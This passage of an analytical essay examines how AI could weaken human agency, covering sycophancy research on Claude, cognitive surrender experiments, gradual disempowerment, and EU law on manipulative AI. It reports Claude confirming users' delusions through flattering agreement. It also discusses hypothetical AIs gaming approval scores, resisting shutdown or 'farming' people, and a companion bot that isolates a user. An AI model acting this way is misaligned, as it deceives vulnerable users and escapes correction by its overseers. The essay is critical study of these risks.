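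In some of the severe cases, users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude told them the evidence confirmed it. Claude most often distorted users' beliefs through flattering agreement, and rarely by making things up. Other users asked Claude to manage their love lives. It wrote complete messages for them to send, including the emojis, and told them how many hours to wait, and they came back for the next message.

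Anthropic stresses that these users weren't passively manipulated. They asked Claude what to do, and it told them instead of helping them decide. That description fits someone who wants help with a text message, but someone in a mental health crisis may not be choosing as freely. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, and the more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the researchers found potential for disempowerment.

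The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users showed signs of having acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are higher, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never mention it in a later conversation.

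Errors in the grading could also make the rates too high. The researchers report that over 95% of Claude's grades were within one level of a human's, but a program that called every conversation mild would also be within one level of every human grade except "severe". Severe reality distortion is so rare that if Claude wrongly found it in 1 of every 2,000 harmless conversations, those mistakes would produce about two thirds of the reported rate. The researchers did find some clear mistakes in a related measure, which was meant to identify users who treated Claude as their master but also picked up users who had told Claude to call them "Master".

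Even with a better grader, the study couldn't show that Claude had changed anyone. It looked at conversations one at a time and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him would have found the same encouragement elsewhere.

### Approval and regret

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They did so much less often than average when there were signs that they had acted against their values. The method partly explains this drop, because the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average, as one would expect if they didn't know they had been misled.

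A company that trained its chatbot directly on these ratings could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would also make it worse. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to choose among the answers. This didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common.

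The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the releases to explain it fully. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so the increase wasn't only due to more people discussing their relationships.

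The people who leave ratings may have changed, though. As chatbots make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users will leave ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of those rated. Anthropic says that flattery has declined from one generation of its models to the next, so flattery alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

### Handing over judgement

People also hand over their judgement on questions with a correct answer. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments that used questions like this with 1,372 people. It distinguishes cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool but keep thinking about the problem, from cognitive surrender, in which they adopt the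 AI's answer as their own with little or no checking.

In the first experiment, some participants worked alone and others could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time. They were also more confident than people who worked alone (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

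The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5%, or about 14 extra mistakes per 100 questions, is a better measure. Across the three experiments, Shaw and Nave classify as surrender 73% of the cases in which people consulted the chatbot when it was wrong. But they count everyone who gave the chatbot's answer, including any who had thought hard and made the same mistake.

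Shaw and Nave accept that it can be sensible to defer to a system that is usually right, and these participants had no reason to suspect that the researchers had told ChatGPT to mislead them.

In another experiment, the researchers paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after each question whether they had got it right. These people rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. People who start checking when they have a reason to haven't lost the ability to judge. But the feedback also showed them that the chatbot made mistakes, and people rarely get such prompt corrections in ordinary life.

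The capacity could still wear away over time, which single-session experiments can't show. Shaw and Nave cite research on doctors who used AI during endoscopies and became worse at diagnosing without it. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that employers who replace junior staff with AI save money now but reduce the supply of future experts, even though AI-written software still depends heavily on people to check and maintain it. Losing the ability to check AI's work is more serious than forgetting how to navigate by the stars, because people need that ability to notice when the AI is wrong.

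### Users who feel more capable

In the Google-funded study *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025. The users most often reported feeling better able to shape their own lives, and this mattered more to them than the chatbot's reliability. One business owner's chatbot said it would make her a presentation for investors, then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, partly because she felt it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult.

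This is evidence against the idea that people drift into using chatbots without regard for their agency. They seem to choose uses they expect will make them more capable. But the researchers recruited only daily users, and people who felt chatbots made them less capable may already have stopped using them. Beacock and colleagues also warn that some of the gains may be illusory or short-lived. Several participants shared that worry, including a man who had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum.

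The largest gains were among people with unstable lives, who resemble the users Sharma and colleagues consider most at risk. Angela, who was juggling several jobs after losing a parent, called her chatbot her "big sister" and credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Claude might well have graded conversations like hers as potentially disempowering if the chatbot had condemned the partner and told her to leave. The chatbot helped her greatly if her partner and manager were as bad as she believed, but otherwise it helped her end a relationship and get someone fired for bad reasons. We can't tell which from a transcript or an interview with Angela.

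The participants rarely felt that AI gave them more influence over government, the labour market or technology itself. Elsa, an actor in Germany, said of AI's effects on society, "I can't stop it." A person can therefore feel more capable in private life while still feeling powerless over the direction of society.

### A loss of agency without a manipulator

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if AI systems never coordinate to seize power. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, later worked on *Who's in Charge?*

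The paper's argument begins with why institutions serve people. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Institutions also need people's work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for more than a century. Even if nobody in the supply chain cares about the customers, people can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money and the customers have earned some too.

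The next premise is that AI could remove this need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex ones. AI may eventually compete with people at nearly all mental work. It can work without rest, developers can copy it cheaply, and employers don't owe it a minimum wage. A company that insisted that people make its decisions would lose business to one that didn't. People would also have less reason to train for jobs they expected to lose, which would make them easier to replace.

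People would then have less influence, even if they weren't poor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that consumer spending starts at 70% of the economy and grows by 2% a year, while the whole economy grows by 10%. After 30 years, consumers can spend 81% more, but their share of the economy has fallen to about 7%. Businesses would have much less reason to care what consumers want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't even meet their basic needs, for example because AI systems have outbid them for land and energy.

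The same thing could happen in politics and culture. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens than one that needed their labour. If AI also produced most art and provided much of people's companionship, culture would depend less on human participation. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI could pursue those rewards more effectively.

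Losing agency in one area could also make losses in other areas harder to resist. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, but companies that profit from AI could spend some of their profits on lobbying and changing public opinion. Weaker laws would bring them more profit, and so more influence. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could become effectively irreversible and might end in human extinction.

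None of these steps requires a manipulator. Managers cut costs, governments look for revenue and customers choose the better or cheaper product. The steps could happen even if every AI system told the truth and did exactly what its owner asked. Manipulation might speed the process up, but Sharma and colleagues agree that it could happen with or without much distortion of people's beliefs and values. The process also differs from farming, because it affects people who are no longer needed, while a farmer needs the herd.

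### Objections and replies

Being needed isn't the only thing that protects people, and sometimes it doesn't protect them. Pensioners and severely disabled people receive care when they can't work. Slave owners needed their slaves and still treated them terribly. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that institutions have committed atrocities while depending on people. They reply that this dependence still left people with some influence, and that systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. They could add that people who can't work usually have relatives and fellow voters who are able to work.

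Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial test. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, argues that such states neglect their citizens because they don't need their labour. It says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. They are better evidence that a government can keep its citizens fairly comfortable while giving them little say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive a shift to oil revenue, at least when the state still needs its people for most other things.

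Another objection is that people will still own companies and buy things. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects people to keep taking part in the economy, "if only as consumers". *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses AI-run corporations, points out that the money from automation has to go somewhere, and that the remedies for some kinds of disempowerment will be political. Kulveit and colleagues accept that shares, welfare payments or a universal basic income could keep people well off. But those incomes would depend on governments still enforcing property rights and paying benefits when they no longer needed the recipients. The tax proposed in *Position* has the same weakness, since it would give governments an income that doesn't depend on workers. Its supporters want it passed soon, while voters still have leverage.

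People might also notice what was happening and stop it. Competition makes it doubtful that a single company could hold back, but a government can bind every company in its territory, as governments did when they banned child labour. The argument therefore holds only if competition between countries is just as hard to control, or if companies gain control of policy before voters act. Both are plausible but not certain. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The lack of a plan is a good reason to work on one, but it doesn't show that none is possible.

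The claim that the loss would be permanent needs further support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that depending on AI doesn't necessarily disempower people, and that the loss is permanent only if they also have no realistic way to regain their influence. For example, people depend on the electricity grid but can still vote to change who runs it. Kulveit and colleagues' best reply is that AI could give governments unprecedented influence over what people believe and do, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. Manipulation matters a great deal at this step, though the earlier steps don't need it.

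*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and says the process starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It says that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions. The feed experiments described earlier don't support such a confident claim, since the effects on political attitudes were mostly small or undetectable. The economic version of the argument is stronger because it depends only on AI being cheap and capable.

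*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume, openly or not, that AI will keep improving without interruption. But progress might stop while AI still needs people to direct and check it, and those people would then keep much of their bargaining power. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people could lose some influence even then. They expect people working with AI to outcompete people working without it before AI competes with people on its own. If people who work with AI routinely let it make their value judgements, they could keep their jobs while their work reflected their own values less and less.

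The central economic step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument is still a prediction. Their own figures show that labour's share of the American economy has been remarkably stable through a century of automation. If they are right, that share should fall a long way and stay down as AI spreads, and governments should depend much less on taxing wages.

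## Whether an AI would have reason to farm humans

An AI, or a company using one, would have reason to farm people only if they could provide something it couldn't get with fewer resources some other way. Gradual disempowerment can also threaten people who have nothing it needs.

### What farming requires

Dairy farming is possible because only cows give cow's milk, no substitute is cheaper, farmers control how the cows live and breed, and the cows can't leave. If any one of these conditions fails, the arrangement is no longer farming. A farmer who gets nothing from his cows is keeping pets. If a cheaper substitute satisfies his customers, he sells the herd. Someone with no control over how animals live and breed is a hunter, and someone whose animals could leave at any time would have to give them a reason to stay.

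Companies that run feeds and chatbots meet some of these conditions. Their users give them attention and data, and an advertiser has no substitute for a possible customer. But the companies control little of their users' lives. Meta decides which posts people see on Instagram, but not where they live, what they eat or whether they have children. A dating app affects who meets whom, but its users can ignore its suggestions. People can also leave, though this is hard when their friends stay, as with the students who would have paid for everyone to quit together. Unlike cattle, people also have governments that can sue the companies. Meta (2026) announced in August that it would pay up to about $18.6 billion to settle litigation by American attorneys general over teenagers' mental health.

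Companies have a reason to farm people but too little control over them to do it. A future AI acting for itself could have much more control if it became powerful enough to decide where people lived and whether they had children, and people might then have nowhere to escape to. But an AI that capable could probably also make most things without human help, so it would probably have no reason to farm people unless they gave it something it couldn't get more easily elsewhere.

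### Energy

In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people in pods as a source of heat and electricity. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 8.4 million joules, which over 24 hours comes to about 100 W. At rest, nearly all of this leaves the body as heat. An engine can turn heat into useful work only by letting it flow from something warm to something cooler, and the largest share it can recover is

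1 − (temperature of the cool side / temperature of the warm side)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a body at 310 K (37°C) in a room at 293 K (20°C), that is 1 − 293/310, or about 5.5%. A person therefore supplies at most about 5 W of useful power, enough for a small LED bulb, in return for 100 W of food.

The machines would get more energy by burning the food. A good power station turns more than a third of its fuel's energy into electricity, so the same food would give over 30 W. Solar panels would be better still, because an ordinary panel converts about 20% of the sunlight that falls on it, while crops store roughly 1%. Growing crops to feed people and then using their body heat would turn at most 0.055% of the sunlight's energy into work, less than a three-hundredth of what the panel gives.

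In the film, people have blocked out the sun, which rules out both solar panels and crops. The machines feed the living on the liquefied dead instead, but one body can feed another person for only a few months. A character also mentions that the machines have a form of fusion, in which case they don't need the people.

Muscles are a better source of energy than body heat, but still a poor one. Someone who pedals a generator at 75 W for eight hours produces 0.6 kilowatt-hours, worth about ten cents at American household prices, which is less than the extra food they need would cost.

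### Attention

Attention is a product with a market price. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, had revenue of $241.6 billion in the four quarters to September 2026. Its accounts show $59.9 billion for the last quarter of 2025 and $117.1 billion for the first half of 2026, and it took in another $64.6 billion from July to September. About 3.64 billion people a day used at least one of its apps in September, so its revenue is about $66 a year for each daily user, or 18 cents a day. About $22 of the $66 is operating profit.

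An American dairy cow gives milk worth several thousand dollars a year, but $66 per user is still plenty because users feed and house themselves. Meta reports average revenue per person, much as a dairy farmer records milk per cow, but this is weak evidence of farming because any business with customers might do the same.

The revenue from farming attention depends on users having money to spend. Advertising brought in about 98% of Meta's revenue in the first half of 2026, and advertisers pay because some of the people who see an advertisement will buy something. In 2025, Meta's customers in the United States and Canada, which have about 5% of the world's people, supplied 39% of its revenue. Some of those customers were paying to reach users elsewhere, but that alone can't explain so large a gap. If AI took most people's jobs and nothing replaced their wages, their attention would be worth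 very little to advertisers, however many hours they spent on their phones. Anyone farming attention for advertising revenue would therefore have to leave people with an income.

An AI acting for itself could use advertising money only while people still sold things it wanted, such as computers and electricity, and it could also earn money in other ways, such as writing software. Attention might be more useful to it as a way to gain power, since it could persuade people who were paying attention to vote for something or to leave it running. But it would need their attention less as it gained power, and persuading them would no longer matter once they couldn't stop it.

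### Data

A company that wants to sell someone shoes needs data about that particular person. An AI that wanted to understand people in general would need data on far fewer people. A survey of 10,000 people chosen at random estimates any percentage to within about 1 point, 19 times out of 20, and a survey of a million narrows the margin to about 0.1 points. Rare conditions and small groups require larger samples, but each extra person soon adds very little.

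Data also differs from milk in that it can be copied. A farmer needs fresh milk every day, while an AI would need new data only when people changed or it had new questions. This would give it a reason to run something like a laboratory with a limited number of subjects, but no reason to keep billions of people.

### Hired labour

AI systems can already get human labour without keeping people captive. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hire people for jobs that need a body. Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles. The jobs can be strange. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes someone who earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that said an AI had hired them. Another person earned €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto City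 Hall for ten minutes and filming it.

The client in Budapest was an artist who wanted to try the site. RentAHuman's founder told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from humans who run or use agents. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from May 2026 and found that the site labelled 87% of the clients as human and 9% as agents or bots. Fewer than half of the jobs required physical action.

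These labels are unreliable. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) studied 303 listings in February and found that about a third came through channels meant for software, although the site had labelled nearly all of those clients as human. But a person can use these channels too, and an agent that posts a job may be doing what its owner asked. Neither count shows how many AI systems hire people for purposes of their own, if any do.

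The 303 listings had attracted 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 each, so workers were competing for the jobs. Some of the conditions were intrusive. YeckehZaare found that clients asked for proof of identity in 31% of listings and for repeated checks or repeated work in 19%. Clients had also cancelled more than half of the listings by the time of the audit. These are the problems of insecure work, and a worker who dislikes the terms can ignore the listing, at least if they have another source of income.

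Hiring people is also usually cheaper than keeping them captive. The median price in February was $25 per worker, so an AI that needed one task a week would pay $1,300 a year. If feeding, housing and guarding a captive cost $10 a day (an invented figure), or $3,650 a year, captivity would be cheaper only if the AI had at least about three tasks a week for each captive. Breeding workers would cost even more, because a child needs many years of care before doing much useful work. Human traffickers can profit from captivity even where labour is cheap, because they spend very little on their captives and work them very hard. But an AI might be able to build machines to do the work instead, which traffickers can't do.

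A capable AI might be able to replace human labour with robots. According to its profile at Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, RentAHuman already has workers collecting data for AI and robotics companies. Such data could help those companies build robots that do the workers' jobs, though RentAHuman expects AI to create more demand for human work. Until robots are good and cheap enough, an AI acting for itself would have a practical reason to keep people alive and cooperative, as Butler argued in 1863. Of all the things an AI could get from farming people, labour gives it the clearest motive, but that motive probably wouldn't be permanent.

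### Approval

Developers already use reward models as a substitute for human approval, because asking people about every answer would be slow and expensive.

A person uses roughly 200 times as much energy as a reward model to compare two answers. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, does about 16 billion arithmetic operations for each word fragment it reads. Comparing two answers of 500 fragments each therefore takes about 16 trillion operations, for which a recent AI chip needs roughly 30 joules. A person's body uses about 100 watts, so a person who takes a minute to compare the same answers uses about 6,000 joules. An AI would therefore have reason to keep people for their approval only if its goal required approval from actual humans rather than scores from a reward model.

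Human rulers often want real people to obey and admire them, and a program that imitates a cheering crowd won't satisfy a dictator who wants this. If he also had AI systems that could watch everyone and guard the borders, he would have both the motive that a future AI probably lacks and the control that companies lack. In this respect, a person using AI is a more plausible farmer of humans than an AI acting for itself.

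### An AI that prized something people make

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against expecting good treatment from an AI that values human products. They are answering people who hope a fairly simple preference would make an AI protect humanity. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of AI research, thought an AI that liked simple explanations would love humans because humans are good at finding them. Musk's company xAI has similarly planned to make its AI care about truth and curiosity.

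Yudkowsky and Soares use symmetry as a neutral example. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, and people make many symmetrical things, such as car wheels. But an AI that loved symmetry could rearrange people's atoms into something more symmetrical, or into factories that made symmetrical objects faster. Keeping people for their symmetry would therefore be a mistake, just as it is to keep them for their heat in *The Matrix*.

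Suppose, though, that the AI's idea of symmetry is so peculiar that only humans satisfy it. Today's humans still wouldn't be the most symmetrical ones possible, so the AI would clone the best specimen or engineer better ones. It also wouldn't let them wander about, because it could keep more of them if it stored them in a small space and used few resources on each. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that these people would probably "wind up in farms". They point out that egg producers put hens in terrible conditions because that was the cheapest way to get eggs, and that breeders have produced chickens with breasts so large that some can't walk. Even farmers who are friendlier to their cattle decide which animals mate.

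The farms wouldn't last either. Start-ups are already trying to make beef without cows, and if they succeed, there will be far fewer cows. An AI that was better than them at rearranging atoms would eventually find a way to make whatever it had wanted from people without using people. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't predict human farming, which they think would require several unlikely assumptions to hold at once. They think an AI with such a preference would most likely not keep people alive at all.

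The history of the horse supports the part about replacement. The United States had roughly 25 million horses and mules around 1915 but only about 3 million by 1960. Tractors and lorries had taken over their work, though horses could still pull as well as before. People kept many of the remaining animals for riding and company, so some animals can survive after they stop being useful if their owners like having them around.

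The argument is weaker if the AI doesn't want as much as possible of the thing it values. Someone who likes eggs doesn't usually turn their whole garden over to hens, because they want only so many eggs and want flowers too. Competition also makes farms harsh, because a farmer who gives hens more room has to charge more than one who doesn't. An AI without rivals wouldn't face that pressure. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that an AI would give up efficiency only for something else it wanted, and that it is unlikely to want a free and happy human population by accident. This seems right, but it means the danger depends on everything the AI wants, not only on whether it values something people make.

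### Whether training on approval makes such a goal likelier

Developers train chatbots to produce answers that people approve of. If this training gave a future system a lasting goal, human approval would be a more likely one than most. That goal would be bad for people, because the AI could get far more approval from people it kept for the purpose than from normal users. A normal user rates an answer now and then, but a kept person could rate one every ten seconds for 16 hours a day, or 5,760 a day. The AI would also prefer people who were easily pleased. In the experiments with simulated users described earlier, the chatbot learned to pick out the users who would reward bad answers. A more powerful system with the same tendency could produce more people like those users.

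There is considerable doubt that AI systems come to value their reward. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, but it doesn't necessarily give the system a desire for the reward. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people mostly want other things, such as food, sex and company, and they use contraception. Similarly, a chatbot trained on approval might acquire a habit of agreeing with people without coming to value their approval.

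The flattery that researchers have measured could come from a system that values approval or from one that only has a habit of flattering. If flattery stopped working, the first should look for other ways to get approval, such as interfering with the ratings, while the second should carry on flattering. But interference wouldn't show that the system valued people's approval, because it might value only the score. In that case, it could give itself a perfect score and would not need human raters, though it might try to stop them from changing the score back.

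Training an AI on human approval gives some reason to expect goals that involve people, but it doesn't make farming likely. Farming would require four conditions to hold together, though each is possible. The system would have to acquire a goal rather than a habit, the goal would have to be approval rather than a score, the approval would have to come from living humans rather than imitations, and the system would need the power to keep people captive.

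### An AI that cares about people a little

Yudkowsky and Soares write that for people to stay alive and well, an AI "has to care about us at least a little". Optimists could argue that a little might be enough. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. Even a very slight concern for the planet's inhabitants could then be enough reason to do so.

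Leaving people free could put everything the AI wanted at risk while it was still gaining power, because they might switch it off or build a rival. It might also care about people in a way they wouldn't choose. If it had only a slight wish to preserve humanity, it could satisfy that wish by keeping a few hundred humans in a reserve, or just a detailed recording.

Many people care slightly about chickens, yet farms keep billions of them in poor conditions because people care more about cheap eggs and meat. Yudkowsky and Soares note that public concern does put pressure on factory farms, so even slight concern can improve conditions. But the same concern protects songbirds much better, because hardly anyone in rich countries wants to eat them. If an AI cared only slightly about people, people would probably be safer if they produced nothing it valued.

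### The kindly keeper

An AI that cared a great deal about people might still decide to manage them, which it could do by breeding people who suit the life it offers, as farmers bred docile cattle. Breeders estimate how much a trait will change in one generation by multiplying the chosen parents' average distance above the population average by the trait's heritability. Heritability is the share of the variation between individuals that comes from genetic differences. Twin studies put the heritability of life satisfaction at roughly a third. If the AI allowed only the more satisfied half of the population to have children, the parents would be about 0.8 standard deviations above average, and their children would be about 0.8 × 0.33 = 0.26 standard deviations above it.

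At that rate, it would take nearly eight generations to raise average satisfaction by two standard deviations, or well over 200 years at 30 years per generation. Poultry breeders get results much sooner because a hen can have chicks before she is a year old. The estimate assumes that heritability and living conditions stay constant. An AI that wanted faster results would have better options, such as editing genes directly or changing people who were already alive.

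Keeping people content would be much faster. The AI could give them pleasant surroundings, keep them entertained and steer them away from wanting anything it didn't plan to provide. If it judged its success by how satisfied people said they were, it could raise the score by improving their lives or by lowering their expectations, and the second might be easier. Even if people were comfortable, they would lose agency, because the AI would be choosing their aims without giving them reasons they could examine.

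Whether an AI that keeps people happy is farming them depends on why it does so. If it wants them to be happy for their own sake, it is keeping them as pets, but if it wants their reports of happiness because its training rewarded such reports, it is farming them for contentment. The people might find it very hard to tell the difference, since in both cases the AI would feed them well and ask how they felt.

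The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people kept by an AI would be unfree even if it was sincerely kind and left them alone. He relies on Philip Pettit's version of republicanism, a theory of freedom. On this theory, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider their interests or opinions, whether or not it ever interferes. For example, a pet may have the run of the house, but only for as long as its owner allows it.

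This conflicts with the more familiar view that people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want, which implies that a contented pet is free if its owner never interferes. Sparrow thinks this view ignores what many employees and many women know from experience, that someone who depends on a powerful person's goodwill has to guess what that person wants and avoid annoying them, even if the person never does anything bad. Pettit's test is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people would fail this test with a superintelligent AI, and would work to please the AI much as dogs and cats work to please their owners.

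Sparrow argues that even a friendly AI that interfered only in people's interests would be a dictator, though a benevolent one. People living under a power are free only if they can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow whoever holds it. Consulting people before acting would be an improvement, but they would still have no remedy if the AI stopped listening, because a superintelligent system could presumably defeat any attempt to remove it.

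The AI's makers might try to guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow doesn't think this is enough either, since the AI could still harm people if it did want to. People would keep their freedom only if the AI could not act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. A fixed limit would also be dangerous if the AI misunderstood people's interests, because nobody could correct it.

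Sparrow's standard is demanding. A machine that could never want to do harm would seem to leave people better off than one that merely hadn't wanted to so far. Freedom in his sense also differs from agency. People under a kindly AI that never interfered could still form their own aims for good reasons and act on them effectively, perhaps more effectively than they can now, but they would have no assurance that this would continue. Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he regards that future as a threat and a reason to reconsider AI research altogether.

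His argument also implies that a company that treats its users badly but can't stop them from leaving has less power over them than a kind AI that nobody could ever switch off. The AI's kindness would not make up for that difference, because the AI could withdraw it.

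## What laws and design changes do against manipulation

People can still challenge the companies that run feeds and chatbots, but Sparrow doubts they could challenge a superintelligent AI. Regulators can order a company to redesign a product, users can sue, and legislators can ban a technique, as Huxley wanted them to do with subliminal messages. Many of the measures against manipulative software took effect only in 2025 or 2026, so their effects are much less clear than their requirements.

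### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that manipulate people into significant harm. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, approved in draft that month, set four conditions for the ban to apply. An authority has to establish all four, along with a plausible causal link between the technique, the person's behaviour and the harm.

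Suppose a company sells subscriptions to a companion chatbot called Mira and trains it by rewarding it when users renew. Mira learns that people with nobody else to talk to are the most likely to renew. Whenever Daniel, a 35-year-old customer, mentions his friends, Mira suggests that they don't really like him. He stops seeing them and becomes severely depressed.

The first condition is that someone has put an AI system on the market or into use, which the company has done. The second is that the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The European Commission wouldn't accept the defence that nobody told Mira to turn Daniel against his friends, because a system can learn to manipulate from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it. The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, so it doesn't matter whether Daniel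 noticed. The law avoids two problems with the definitions discussed in the first section, because it doesn't require the influence to be hidden or the manipulator to have intentions. The company would have a better defence if the behaviour was incidental and it had taken appropriate steps to prevent serious harm.

The third condition is that the technique aims to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or has that effect, and so leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the group, but they can consider a particular person if the manipulation is highly personalised. The company's own product tests could be the best evidence. Suppose users given a version of Mira that never criticised their friends kept making plans with friends, while the other users stopped. The company would struggle to deny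 that the criticism caused the difference.

Finally, the behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Severe depression would probably qualify, but a few late nights would not. The company isn't responsible for harm caused by outside events it couldn't have foreseen, so its lawyers would want to know whether Daniel had recently lost a job or a parent.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Under this ban, the authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, so the case would be easier to prove if Daniel were 15. Loneliness alone doesn't count as a social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely.

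National authorities can fine a company that breaks the ban up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are high. The ban also excludes lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and gives people accurate information. Much of the influence described in earlier sections would probably be legal too, because it doesn't cause significant harm. A companion app that delays a user's goodbye by 90 seconds is manipulative, but the delay does the user little harm. A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to empty someone's bank account could meet every condition of the ban, but this is fraud, which was already illegal.

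Fines would be a poor measure of whether the ban works, because they don't count companies that quietly drop a tactic on their lawyers' advice. Researchers could learn more by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' test of how companion apps reply when users say goodbye, using both European and American accounts, and comparing the replies.

### Cases against addictive design

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose, including to mental health, and to take reasonable and effective measures against those risks. The Commission can win a case by showing that a company's assessment or safeguards were inadequate, without proving that a feed harmed anyone in particular.

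In February 2026 the Commission accused TikTok of breaching these duties with features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that this was the Commission's first legal position on the design of a social media service. The Commission made similar accusations against Facebook and Instagram in July. According to KIRO 7's *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle design features it calls addictive*, the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, encourage breaks more effectively and make its recommendations less "engagement-oriented".

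A second case against TikTok, in November, concerns what the feed shows. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" in which users who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026), and Meta also disputes the findings against it. The Commission issued all three sets of findings as preliminary, so the companies could reply before any final decision. A fine could reach 6% of global revenue, which Duffy's *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds* (2026) puts at more than $12 billion for Meta.

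There is better evidence that the existing safeguards are weak than that the proposed changes would work. Duffy cites a report in which researchers at New York University and Northeastern University found that 66% of Instagram's safety tools for young people either didn't work or were too hard to find. The researchers also criticised how easily teenagers could dismiss reminders about their time on the app. Meta replied that the reminders were meant to leave the decision to teenagers, although parents could set strict limits. As for the proposed changes, none of the experiments described earlier isolated the effect of infinite scroll. The Commission could measure that effect by having Meta remove infinite scroll for randomly chosen users and publish the results.

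On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act. It would ban interfaces that trick people into decisions and let adults switch off four kinds of feature, which Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) lists:

- autoplay and other uninterrupted use without regular stopping points
- notifications unrelated to the user's own activity
- rewards for using a service at set times or more often
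- features that simulate personal relationships

Companies couldn't offer these features to minors at all. Some platforms would instead come under the EU Kids Act, a separate proposal from September.

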